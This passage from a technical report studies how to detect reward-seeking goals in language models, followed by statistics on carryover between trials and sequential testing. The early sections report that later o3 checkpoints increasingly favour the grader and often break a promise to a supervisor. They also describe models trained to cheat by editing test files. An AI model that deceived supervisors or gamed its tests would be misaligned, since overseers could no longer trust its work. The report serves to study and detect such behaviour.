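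### Checking the method on models with known goals

To check the revised design, Højmark and colleagues made three model organisms, each with a known goal, from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. For each one, they put the original model in simulated offices where the grader, the users and the leadership wanted incompatible things, and told it to serve one of them. They kept the runs in which it obeyed and rewrote its reasoning so that serving this party appeared to be its own goal. Then they finetuned a copy of the model on the edited runs.

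When the organisms were asked which party they served, the grader organism named the grader 99% of the time, the user organism named users 82%, and the leadership organism named the leadership 94%. In new office tasks, they served their own party in 67%, 72% and 70% of runs, respectively.

After training on the conflicting documents, each organism favoured its own party on short Python tasks. With the grader set against users, the grader organism's use of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the two copies. The leadership and grader organisms also favoured their own parties on three more complicated coding tasks, but the user organism sided slightly with the grader on all three.

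The researchers attribute this to the user organism rather than the measurement, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the user organism had learned its role least well. That explanation is plausible, but a check is less demanding if its failures can be attributed to the organism. Better evidence for the measurement is that, on all four tasks, training the organism to serve users moved its gap towards users compared with the original model.

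Passing such a check also doesn't guarantee that a method works on other models. The test that put the conflict in the prompt passed its check with instructed models, but its results for GPT-5.5 indicated opposite goals depending on one added label.

### What the o3 checkpoints did

The four parties formed six pairs. For each pair, the researchers finetuned two mirror-image copies in each of three styles, which made 36 copies of each o3 checkpoint and 144 across the four checkpoints. They ran these copies on 14 coding tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against all three rivals, and the probability that each increase was real rounded to 1.000. The gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less. If later checkpoints had simply become more obedient to any party in the documents, those gaps should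 have grown too.

The gap between grader and users clearly grew on short Python problems, but it probably shrank on coding tasks that contained an ethical dilemma.

To see whether the same thing affected honesty, Højmark and colleagues wrote documents about situations in which an agent can finish its task only by secretly breaking a rule. For one copy, the grader rewarded finishing at any cost and OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. For the other, these preferences were reversed. The test was a coding task that required a restricted tool, and to get access, the agent had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent made this promise and broke it. The last column is the log-odds gap, calculated from the published rates.

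| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.21 |

For the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were 87/13, or 6.7, under one set of beliefs and 9/91, or 0.099, under the other. These odds differ by a factor of 68, or 4.21 in natural log odds. For the early checkpoint, they differ by a factor of 2.

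Finetuning the late checkpoint on documents that said the grader rewarded finishing barely changed how often it broke its promise, while the opposite documents made it keep its word in most runs. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, probably because they discussed honesty so much. Comparing a finetuned copy with the unmodified model would have mixed up this effect with the grader's influence. Comparing the two finetuned copies with each other avoids the problem, because both share the effect. The pattern was the same in a second task, where the agent could avoid a serious loss by falsifying a regulatory report.

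#### Models that learned to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained on coding problems, rewarding any solution that passed automatic tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. A model can learn this trick as a narrow habit without reasoning about a grader, so the two models would not necessarily favour the grader by a large margin.

On comprehensions in short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with published weights, it rose only from 2 to 15. One possible reason is that the documents concerned OpenAI and were less relevant to a Chinese model. Redwood also had the impression that the cheating training affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models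 used, which makes it more likely that gpt-oss-120b learned something broader than a trick.

### Choosing the tests by calculation

The researchers designed all these tests by hand and ran them as a fixed suite, without using an information criterion to choose the parties, styles or tasks. But the organisms provide the predictions that such a criterion needs, without the compute-heavy planning that the mazes required.

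The following calculation is original to this report. It assumes that a model is equally likely to serve the grader or its users, and that it behaves like the corresponding organism. The published figures don't include two of the rates needed, so these are also assumed. For the office task, the assumption is that the user organism always served someone and, when it didn't serve users, chose the grader and the leadership equally often. For the Python task, the assumption is that the user organism had no preference. It actually leaned towards users, so the true information gain is higher than calculated.

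| Test | Outcome recorded | Grader organism | User organism | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whom it serves | Names the grader | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Office task with conflicting wishes | Serves the grader | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Python task after finetuning on documents | Uses the grader's style | 0.905 | 0.50 | at least 0.15 |

The 0.905 follows from the 81-point gap. Averaged over the two copies, the share of programs in the grader's style is 0.5 + 0.81/2.

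This criterion favours asking the model directly, but a real reward-seeker may say that it serves users because it expects graders to like that answer. It would then name the grader as rarely as the user organism does, and the question would yield 0 bits. The organisms answer frankly because their training examples stated the goal openly. Their predictions are good enough for choosing tests only where the real model has no more reason to hide its goal than they do. This favours the Python task, whose prompt doesn't mention a conflict.

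The organisms' behaviour also helps in choosing the task for tests that use documents. The grader organism and the user organism lean in opposite directions on short Python problems, but both lean towards the grader on the three complicated tasks. The short problems should therefore separate the two goals best, and they take the least time to run.

Some styles are useless on particular tasks. In the broken-promise task, Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote code that catches errors, whatever the grader's supposed preference, and this also made the average gap there very uncertain. A few trial runs of the original model would have revealed the problem before any finetuning.

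The number of runs a comparison needs depends heavily on the model. With the grader set against users, the gap on comprehensions was 29 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 83 in the cheating version, so 64.5% of the original's programs and 91.5% of the cheating version's were in the grader's style. If the model being tested is the cheating version, each program shifts the odds towards that conclusion by 0.29 bits on average, and at that rate 23 programs take even odds to 99 to 1. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 0 points in the original and 7 in the cheating version, and the same shift takes about 1,900 programs.

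Those figures are calculated as if each program were independent evidence, but programs from one finetuned copy share the effects of its training. Højmark and colleagues repeated one finetuning run five times with slightly different samples of documents, using a smaller model and an earlier recipe. The rate of comprehensions varied between 82% and 86%. That four-point spread is small next to an 83-point gap, but it is more than half of Kimi's 7-point gap. For Kimi, an investigator would learn more from several new pairs of copies than from thousands of additional programs by the same pair.

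An adaptive design could also save finetuning, since running an existing pair of copies on another task takes little compute. The organisms' gaps for different pairs of parties were strongly correlated across the three styles, so after a clear result with comprehensions, testing quotation marks adds little information about the goal. It does guard against the first result being peculiar to comprehensions. An investigator could start each checkpoint with one style and finetune further copies only where the result was ambiguous. Half of the 36 copies set two parties other than the grader against each other. A criterion that considered only two goals would rank most of these low, but they provided the evidence that later checkpoints hadn't just become more obedient in general.

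### What else could produce the gap

A model can act on an implanted belief only if it recalls that belief. The o3 checkpoints recalled the documents well when asked directly but seldom mentioned them while coding, and the late checkpoint mentioned them more often than the early one. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only runs in which the model correctly recalled a party's preference, and the gap in favour of the grader still grew. On the ten tasks added for o3, however, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs, so the comparison there rests on very few examples.

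The checkpoints also wrote almost exclusively about the grader's wishes, rather than those of users or the leadership. This weakens the case that the revised design removed belief transfer. A model that remembers only the grader's preference may assume that its users share it, as the leadership organism did with EU law. It would then write in the grader's style to serve users, and both copies would show a gap in the grader's favour. Better recall of the rival's wishes while coding would rule this out. The broken-promise runs are some evidence against this explanation, since in at least one the model recalled what the leadership wanted and broke its promise anyway.

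A model's poor recall may be a sign of its goal. When the documents described conflicts between EU law and the leadership, the leadership organism recalled what the leadership preferred almost perfectly, but recalled what EU law favored only 27% of the time. After training on only the documents about EU law, it recalled what the law favored every time. In some of the wrong answers, it recalled both preferences and then gave the one it predicted the leadership would like.

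The documents may also have been more convincing about some parties than others. It is easier to believe that a grader checks for quotation marks than that a company's leadership cares about them. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a fixed difference can't explain a change between checkpoints. They also asked an early and a late checkpoint how realistic the documents looked, and the later one gave slightly lower ratings for all the parties. They consider this weak evidence because a model's stated opinion of a document may not match the document's effect in training. They suggest, but haven't run, a test that would set the grader against an official style guide for Python. A model that had only become more absorbed in software engineering should then have less reason to side with the grader.

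Finetuning on false claims can have wider effects. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that it made true and false statements harder to distinguish using a model's internal activity. The two copies in each pair get matching training, so damage that affects both equally should largely cancel out of the gap between them. But the conclusions concern the original model, which the researchers didn't compare with its finetuned copies on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

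A more capable model might notice that its beliefs had changed, and developers could train models to detect implanted claims. The researchers scanned about 80,000 runs for signs that a model suspected the documents. They found one such run, in which a cheating model briefly wondered whether the grader's supposed preference was a red herring. The scan could detect only suspicion that a model put into words.

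They also had to revise their recipe many times before it worked reliably. If it found no gap in a new model, they couldn't tell whether the finetuning had failed or the model wasn't reward-seeking. Their evidence for growth comes from a single training run. Nearly all the tasks were short coding problems, so a model that follows its grader there may behave differently in conversation or on a project that takes days.

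The gap also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding further training that would change it. Both adapt to the grader while the grader has power over them. A model with one of the neighbouring goals that Redwood Research describes, such as being deployed, might do the same. One way to separate the first two would be to implant the belief that the grader still scores every answer but the scores no longer affect the model. A model that wants approval for its own sake should keep writing in the grader's style, while one that was only protecting another aim would have no reason to.

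## When one trial changes the next

The calculations so far have multiplied the predictions for separate trials, which is correct only if the agent's goal is all that links its choices. But an earlier trial can also change how the agent behaves in a later one, which statisticians call *carryover*. Carryover is rarely avoidable with people and animals because they remember earlier trials. With language models, investigators often cause it by keeping a record of earlier trials in the prompt.

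### Six potions and 144 free choices

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) studies what people and language models aim for when nobody sets them a goal. In its alchemy game, the player picks one of six potions on each trial, then tries to brew it by choosing two or four ingredients in the right order. The recipes never change, and the player sees whether each attempt worked. After 12 practice trials with assigned potions, the player chooses freely for 144 trials. A surprise 32-trial test then covers the six recipes and two new ones.

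The 175 human players saw the game on a screen. Five language models played a text version, with each model's 50 runs spread over ten variants that shuffled the potions' positions and recipes. Each new prompt listed all of the model's previous choices and their results, so the prompt for its hundredth free choice contained 111 records.

| Player | Repeated the last potion | Spread of choices (bits, at most 2.58) | Average place of the favourite (0 = first, 5 = last) | Attempts that worked |
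|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 2.41 | 2.1 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 2.18 | 1.7 | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0.17 | 2.4 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0.17 | 0.0 | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 0.29 | 3.6 | 68% |
| Centaur | 35% | 2.03 | 1.2 | 26% |

Centaur is a model that researchers trained on the results of psychology experiments so that it would imitate people.

Molinaro and colleagues write that most models favoured the first potion on the list. Their averages strongly support this only for Claude, which favoured the first potion in all 50 runs. Centaur leaned the same way, GPT-5 showed no such bias, and Qwen preferred later options.

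GPT-5 and Claude repeated themselves equally often, but apparently for different reasons. GPT-5 usually found an easy recipe and kept brewing it. It then got only 22% of the six recipes right in the surprise test. Claude kept asking for the first potion and failing to make it.

A high repeat rate doesn't prove carryover, because an agent that wants one potion will repeat itself even if every trial is independent. With independent trials, the repeat rate would equal the sum of the squared shares of the six potions. People spread their choices evenly enough that this comes to about 20%, far below their actual 54%. GPT-5 chose one potion so often that the same calculation gives about 95%, slightly above its actual rate. The calculation is rough because it starts from averages over players, but people's choices clearly depended on one another (they often tried several recipes in a row for the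 same potion), while GPT-5's repeats alone give no evidence that its choices did.

Two goal hypotheses fit a typical GPT-5 run equally well. Either the model is trying to make this particular potion, or it is trying to repeat whatever it made last time. Molinaro and colleagues cut the visible history to 12, 24, 48 or 120 trials and found that the models' choices of goal hardly changed. This doesn't rule out carryover between trials, because the pattern is as clear in twelve records of the same potion as in 140.

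The model's only memory of the game is the text in its prompt, so an investigator could separate the hypotheses by inserting a history in which the model had been brewing some other potion. Suppose the habit hypothesis predicts that the model will continue with the inserted potion 90% of the time, and the preference hypothesis predicts 5%. One choice after such a history would then give 0.62 bits of information about which hypothesis is right, whereas another trial in the ordinary run gives almost none.

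### What dependence does to the evidence

Suppose neighbouring outcomes have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, to ρ² two trials apart and ρ³ three apart. Then n trials measure the agent's average behaviour about as precisely as

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. This is the *effective sample size*. With ρ = 0.5, 100 trials carry the information of about 33.

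An investigator who ignores the dependence between trials ends up with an overconfident posterior. Suppose one goal predicts an outcome on 60% of trials and its rival predicts it on 40%, and the outcome occurs in 56 of 100 trials. Each occurrence multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each absence divides them by 1.5, so if the trials were independent, the 12 extra occurrences would turn even odds into 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, a posterior of 99%. If dependence cuts the evidence to a third, the odds are only 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, a posterior of 84%.

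Correlation between trials also makes wrong conclusions more common. If the 40% goal is the true one, 100 independent trials push the odds past 99 to 1 in favour of the wrong goal roughly one time in 1,000. With a correlation of 0.5, this happens about one time in 30.

The remedy is to let each prediction depend on the previous outcome. With this much carryover, under the first goal the outcome has probability 0.8 if it occurred on the previous trial and 0.3 if it didn't. Under the second goal, these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2. When the first goal is true, each trial shifts the log odds towards it by 0.039 bits on average. Independent trials would shift them by 0.117 bits, three times as much.

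Correlation that doesn't fade reduces the information from each trial far more. If every pair of trials in a conversation had a correlation of 0.5, however far apart, 100 trials would give about as much information as two independent ones. Even a weak correlation of this kind matters when many trials share it. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) had 8,387 scores from 63 test items, or about 133 per item. Scores on the same item had a correlation of only 0.066, but together the scores were equivalent to roughly 870 independent ones.

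In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a language model's answer depends on its previous one. They recorded whether each answer in a conversation showed a behaviour such as refusing a request. They then computed how often an answer with the behaviour was followed by another with it, and how often an answer without it was followed by another without it. These two rates add up to 1 if the previous answer makes no difference, and any excess over 1 is the correlation between consecutive answers. On two collections of harmful requests, the sum averaged 1.57 and 1.59 over three open models. At that level, 100 answers would be worth about 27 independent ones.

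Much of that probably comes from the order of the questions rather than from carryover. Simhi and colleagues had placed similar questions next to each other, and a model that refuses one request for a weapon will refuse the next without remembering the first. In a second analysis, on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, they held the question fixed and varied only the previous answer. The sums were between 1.03 and 1.20 across six data sets, so 100 answers were worth between 67 and 94 independent ones. An investigator should therefore measure the correlation with the question held fixed, since similar questions can produce a large correlation by themselves.

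### What a reset can restore

An earlier trial can reach a later one by several routes, and each needs its own reset.

| Route | Reset | What the reset can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation context | Start a new conversation | The same model, if its provider has updated it since |
| Stored memory | Delete the memories or switch them off | The assistant that users meet, which keeps its memory |
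| Files in a sandbox | Rebuild the machine from a clean copy | Anything the agent changed elsewhere, and the machine's speed on the day |
| A recurrent network's hidden state | Set it to its starting value | Weights that changed between trials |
| Learning between trials | Reload the saved weights | A person or an animal, who has no saved copy |
| Inferring that this is a test | Start a new conversation | Ignorance of clues in the test itself, or of similar tests seen in training |

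Temkit measured the first route. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts that were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly split. In 15.3% of combinations of model, item and history, the model's usual verdict after that history differed from its verdict in a fresh conversation. Some of these differences must be chance, since an unsure model can also give different verdicts in two fresh conversations. Temkit describes the overall shift as a move towards "no", but in a follow-up that read two models' probabilities directly, every history raised the probability of "yes". The earlier verdicts did change later ones, but the direction of the change is uncertain.

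Old information can still influence a model after it has been told that the facts have changed. *Lost with a Map* (2026) describes conversations in which a new value replaced an old one. Four turns later, the original mention of the old value still strongly affected the answers of all eight models, and in four of them it had more influence than the new one.

Some assistants save notes about a user and retrieve them later, so one trial can affect the next even in a new conversation. *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) reports that irrelevant memories brought little improvement, but agents still often echoed them. An investigator can isolate the effect of memory by asking the same question with and without the saved notes, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) uses three versions, with no history, the full transcript, or only retrieved memories.

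Agents that use tools leave traces outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* counts the final state of the environment as the outcome of a trial, for example whether a flight reservation exists in the database. If the investigator doesn't clear the database, a reservation from the first trial can make the second look like a success. Even a clean copy of the environment can contain the answer. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, agents could sometimes find it in a project's version history, and NIST, the US standards agency, notes that published logs let outsiders check how far this had affected the leaderboard. Computing resources can also change the results when the files are identical. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on one coding benchmark differed by 6 percentage points between the machines with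 the most and the fewest resources.

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Setting this state to zero between trials erases what it held, and comparing the network's behaviour with and without the reset shows how much it carried over. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (2026) proposes making this comparison at increasing delays, in language models with an added memory, to trace a forgetting curve. Resetting to zero makes sense only if the network also started from zero in training. Otherwise the reset puts it in a state it has never been in, and its behaviour there may reveal little about its goal.

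### Washout, order and chance

Medical researchers deal with carryover in *crossover trials*, where each patient takes two drugs in turn. Comparing each patient's responses to the two drugs keeps differences between patients from affecting the comparison, but the first drug may still be in the blood when the second course begins. Researchers therefore leave a *washout period* between courses, long enough for the first drug to disappear. Psychologists use rest breaks or unrelated tasks for the same purpose.

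In a drug trial, a washout period lets one treatment clear the body before the next begins. Waiting doesn't clear a language model's context, so the nearest equivalent is to add filler between trials, and the evidence that this works is poor. Temkit put five mostly negative verdicts at the start of a 50-turn conversation, followed by 45 evenly balanced ones. The average score moved by 36 points from its value in a fresh conversation, compared with 39 when the five came at the end. Temkit concludes that position doesn't matter, but in the same two models, balanced verdicts alone had moved the score by 30 and 45 points, so the filler may have caused most of the shift.

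Fifty factual questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", did less harm. They moved one model by 5 points, which could be chance, and the other by 18. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) found that one neutral message before the test changed the measured bias of all eight models, raising it in seven and lowering it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Starting a fresh conversation uses fewer tokens than adding filler and works better.

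When a reset is impossible, researchers can *counterbalance* the order, giving half the patients drug A first and the other half drug B first. Let τ be the true advantage of A over B, let everyone improve by p in the second period, and let each drug leave an effect, c_A or c_B, on the period after it. The measured advantage of A is τ − p − c_A in the first group and τ + p + c_B in the second. The average of the two is

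τ + (c_B − c_A)/2

The improvement over time cancels out, and so does carryover if it is equal for both drugs. Unequal carryover remains in the comparison no matter how many patients take part. In Temkit's data, a history of mostly "no" verdicts moved an item's score by 17 points on average and a history of mostly "yes" by 11, so an investigator can't assume carryover is equal.

Counterbalancing can also hide a bias that matters. The ten versions of the alchemy game put different potions first, so averaging over them would make Claude look indifferent between potions when it was choosing by position every time. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) warns of this in models that consistently choose one answer position, and excludes such a model from its comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman had their judges read each pair of entries in both orders, which is sound as long as someone also checks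 the results for each order separately.

With many tests, there are too many orders to balance, so researchers draw a random sequence for each participant. Randomising stops carryover from systematically favouring one hypothesis, but the trials remain correlated, which reduces the effective sample size. Randomising can also weaken the correlation. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled unrelated questions together, the previous answer had much less effect on the next one.

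The size of an order effect depends on the agent. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), changing the order of the information shifted GPT-4o's ratings slightly but had no detectable effect on people's or Claude's. A pilot study with human volunteers therefore can't show that order won't affect a language model.

### When the carryover is the subject

If users will talk to an agent for hours at a time, testing it in a thousand fresh conversations measures behaviour that those users will rarely see. In that case, the investigator also wants to know how the agent's behaviour depends on what came earlier in the conversation.

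Marcus Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated the effect of one answer on the next by writing the model's first answer himself. He gave 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding, and set the first answer to "Yes" in one copy and "No" in the other. The copies differed in a single token, so any difference in the second answer came from the first. Across 3,600 ordered pairs, the first answer usually shifted the second, sometimes toward the same answer and sometimes toward the opposite one.

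Armstrong also removed most of the effect by deleting one direction from the model's internal activity, after which at most 17% of the effect remained in any model. This is closer to a washout than filler is, but it requires access to the model's internals, and in two models it also changed the answers to questions asked on their own.

Molinaro and colleagues ran a second game in which progress carries over from one trial to the next. Players fill a net with one kind of sea creature and lose their progress if they switch to another. People hold on to a choice for longer than they should, and GPT-5 held on for even longer. Claude abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. The game shuffled the options on every trial, so a preference for the first position can't explain this persistence.

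Comparing two question orders can miss carryover. One check, the QQ equality, tests whether two answers disagree equally often in both orders. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) gives a mechanism that always passes this check but still produces order effects. Armstrong's approach of fixing the earlier answer tests for carryover more directly.

### When the answers determine the order

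Investigators fix the sequences in a crossover trial before it starts. They can't do this in an adaptive design, because each answer determines the next test. Suppose an agent refuses a first request, and the investigator follows up with a second request meant to reveal why. The agent refuses again, partly because it has just refused. Agents that accepted the first request get a different second one, so the investigator never sees the follow-up without a refusal before it. Testing more agents won't show how much the first refusal contributed to the second, since the same rule applies to every agent.

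Adaptive designs also tend to choose the tests where carryover is strongest, because they favor situations where the agent could go either way, such as near-ties in comparisons between outcomes. In Temkit's data, history affected verdicts about twice as much when the model was unsure of them in a fresh conversation.

When the agent is a program, the conflict mostly disappears if the investigator remembers the earlier results and the agent doesn't. Each test runs in a fresh copy, and only the investigator's posterior carries over from one test to the next. The investigator can then freely use earlier answers to choose later tests. Ten copies of GPT-5, each asked for its first free choice after the same practice trials, would reveal more about its initial preference than 144 consecutive choices by one copy.

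People and animals can't be reset between trials, so investigators have to accept some loss of information. They can give each person one test and use the answer to choose the next person's test, but differences between people then add noise. Alternatively, they can choose some tests at random, say one in five. Because earlier answers don't influence the choice of those tests, investigators can use the results to estimate how much the previous trial matters and include that effect in their predictions for all the other tests.

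A stopping rule also needs predictions that account for carryover to remain valid when trials depend on each other. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes, which require the correct average for each trial given everything that came before it. A prediction that ignores carryover doesn't give that average.

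## Deciding when the evidence is enough

An investigator who chooses each test after seeing the last result can also choose when to stop. With ordinary statistics, stopping as soon as the results look convincing makes wrong conclusions more common. Suppose a coin-seeking agent picks up a coin placed off its route in 90% of CoinRun levels. The investigator conventionally computes a *p-value*, which here is the probability that a coin-seeker would miss the coin at least as often as the agent being tested did. If it is 5% or less, the investigator rejects the hypothesis that the agent seeks the coin. An investigator who runs 20 levels and computes the p-value once will wrongly reject a coin-seeker 4.3% of the time. One who computes it after each of up to 20 levels, and stops the first time it is 5% or less, will do so 9.1% of the time.

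Testing the data repeatedly during collection raises the false-positive rate. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites simulations in which researchers tested their data after 10 observations and after every 10 more. With five tests, the false-positive rate reached 14.3%. *Big little lies* notes that a researcher with unlimited resources who kept testing would be guaranteed a significant result eventually, and mentions a survey in which 15.6% of respondents admitted to stopping data collection once their result was significant.

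### Wald's test

The *sequential probability ratio test* lets an observer check the evidence after every observation without this problem. Abraham Wald (1945) developed it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* for inspecting manufactured goods. It needs two hypotheses with definite predictions. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the agent simply moves right, which leads it to pick up the coin in 30% of these levels. A miss has probability 0.7 under the rival and 0.1 under the coin hypothesis, so each miss multiplies the evidence against the coin hypothesis by 7. A pick-up has probabilities 0.3 and 0.9, so it multiplies that evidence by 1/3.

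The evidence starts at 1, and the investigator sets an upper and a lower limit. To keep both kinds of error to about 5%, Wald's formulas give limits of 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.05/0.95 = 1/19. Two misses in a row bring the evidence to 49, and the investigator concludes that the agent moves right. Three pick-ups in a row bring it to 1/27, and the investigator concludes that the agent seeks the coin. After a miss, a pick-up and another miss, the evidence is about 16, so the investigator keeps testing.

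A fixed design would need seven levels to keep both error rates under 5%, with three or more misses leading to the conclusion that the agent is not seeking the coin. Wald's sequential test takes 4.1 levels on average if the agent seeks the coin and 3.7 if it moves right.

### Choosing the next test as well

Wald's investigator repeats one kind of test. Herman Chernoff extended the method in 1959 to investigators who can choose among several, and Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, gives his own account of the idea. As in the odd-coin simulations, the investigator provisionally treats the leading hypothesis as true, then chooses the test that best separates it from its nearest rival, meaning the one that would take longest to rule out. Speed here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence I, as in Box and Hill's rule. Since no single test may work against every rival,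 the rule allows a mixture, with a share wₜ for each test t:

maximise over w: the smallest value, among the rivals j, of Σ wₜ Iₜ(leader, j)

In the CoinRun example with three goals, test B put the coin off the route and test C put a false end wall halfway along. If the coin hypothesis leads, Chernoff's rule always selects B, which separates the coin from both rivals. If the end wall leads, it always selects C. If moving right leads, B gives evidence only against the coin, at 1.49 bits per level, and C only against the wall, at 1.65 bits. The investigator therefore picks the next level at random, B with probability 53% and C with 47%, which gives 0.78 bits per level against each rival.

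Under Chernoff's stopping rule, the investigator stops when the probability of the competing hypothesis has fallen to roughly the cost of one more test, on a scale where a wrong conclusion costs 1. If a test costs a thousandth as much as a mistake, the investigator stops when that probability reaches about 0.001. Chernoff proved that when the cost per test is small enough, any procedure that does noticeably better than his when one hypothesis is true does far worse when another is true.

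That guarantee applies to long investigations. Chernoff himself criticises the rule for trusting the leading hypothesis as much after a few observations as after many, a weakness that let Box and Hill's rule overtake it in the odd-coin simulations. The theory also breaks down when there is no gap between the hypotheses. If the question is whether an agent takes the coin more or less than half the time, a rate of 50.1% is almost impossible to tell from 49.9%, so the investigator has to accept either answer for rates close to 50%.

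The proof also assumes that every test separates every pair of hypotheses, a condition that *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012) states for more than two hypotheses. Neither B nor C meets it. The paper addresses this by occasionally running a randomly chosen test, regardless of which hypothesis the evidence currently favors.

### Evidence as winnings

Statisticians now often describe sequential evidence as a bet. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis under test, called the *null*. If the null is true, the odds are fair and the gambler cannot get richer on average. If the gambler grows rich anyway, the null is probably false.

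In the coin example, the null gives a miss a probability of 0.1, so fair odds pay 10 for every unit staked on a miss. They pay 1.11 for every unit staked on a pick-up. The gambler believes the agent moves right and splits the money accordingly, with 70% on a miss and 30% on a pick-up. A miss then turns 1 unit into 7, and a pick-up turns it into 1/3, the same multipliers as in Wald's test. If the null is true, the average multiplier is

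0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1

An *e-process* is a running total of this kind. It never goes below 0, and if the null is true, its expected value is at most 1 at whatever moment the investigator decides to stop. *Ville's inequality* turns this into an error rate. If the null is true, then for any threshold c,

P(the e-process ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20. If more than one in twenty such gamblers got there, their average holding would exceed the 1 they started with, which is impossible at fair odds. Rejecting the coin-seeking hypothesis only when the holding reaches 20 therefore keeps the risk of a false rejection to at most 5%, even if the investigator checks after every level and doesn't fix the number of levels in advance.

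Two misses in a row are enough, since they bring the total to 49. If the agent really moves right, each level adds 0.7 log₂ 7 − 0.3 log₂ 3 = 1.49 bits of evidence on average. A threshold of 20 corresponds to log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, so reaching it should take about 4.32 / 1.49 = 2.9 levels. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) show in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that this estimate becomes accurate for high thresholds. At a threshold of 20 it is slightly optimistic, because the total jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it, and the exact average is 3.9 levels. About half of all right-moving agents fail after two levels, and 85% fail within five. The jump past the threshold also lowers the true rate of false rejections to 1.9%.

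(A threshold of 20 is not simply another way of writing a p-value of 0.05, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) warns. Two misses in two levels have a p-value of 0.01 but multiply the evidence by only 49.)

#### What can go wrong with the bet

If the gambler bets using the wrong rates for the rival hypothesis, the test remains valid but evidence accumulates more slowly. Staking 95% on a miss instead of 70% still gives an average multiplier of 1 if the agent seeks the coin, but if the agent moves right, the evidence grows by an average of 1.02 bits per level instead of 1.49. Betting according to the rival's true rates gives the fastest long-run growth.

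*Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the betting strategy whose evidence grows fastest in the long run can be a poor one when rejection is useful only if it comes early. In the coin example, an investigator who can run only three levels and bets at the rival's rates will catch a right-moving agent 49% of the time, because the evidence reaches 20 only if the first two levels are both misses. Smaller stakes, chosen so that any two misses out of three reach 20, catch it 78% of the time and still keep false rejections under 5%.

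Being wrong about the null is more serious. If a coin-seeker takes the coin in only 80% of levels, rather than the assumed 90%, the average multiplier is 1.67 instead of 1, and the investigator will wrongly reject about 13% of such coin-seekers. A rate above 90% does no harm, because the average multiplier then falls below 1. The safe choice for the null is therefore the lowest rate that a coin-seeker could plausibly have, although evidence against other agents will then build up more slowly. That rate may be well below 90%, since the agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained to go for the coin took it in only 71.70% of levels.

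The investigator may also switch between tests. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) proves that the error guarantee holds under any rule for choosing the next test from earlier results, provided that every available bet has an average multiplier of at most 1 under the null, given everything that has happened so far. Carryover between trials can violate this condition. When the condition holds, the choice of test affects only how long the investigation takes. The paper's method uses the results to learn which test yields the most evidence, and in the long run its evidence grows as fast as if the investigator had known the best test from the start.

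### How many repeats noise requires

The same calculation shows how many more tests are needed when an agent sometimes acts against its own goal. Suppose two goals predict opposite outcomes for a test. The table gives the average number of tests needed to reject the wrong goal, assuming the results are independent and the investigator knows the agent's error rate. A threshold of 20 limits false rejections to 5%, and a threshold of 1,000 limits them to 0.1%.

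| How often the agent acts against its goal | Tests to reach 20 | Tests to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 20% | 5 | 8.3 |
| 30% | 10 | 22.5 |
| 40% | 40 | 90 |
| 45% | 150 | 350 |
| 49% | 3,750 | 8,650 |

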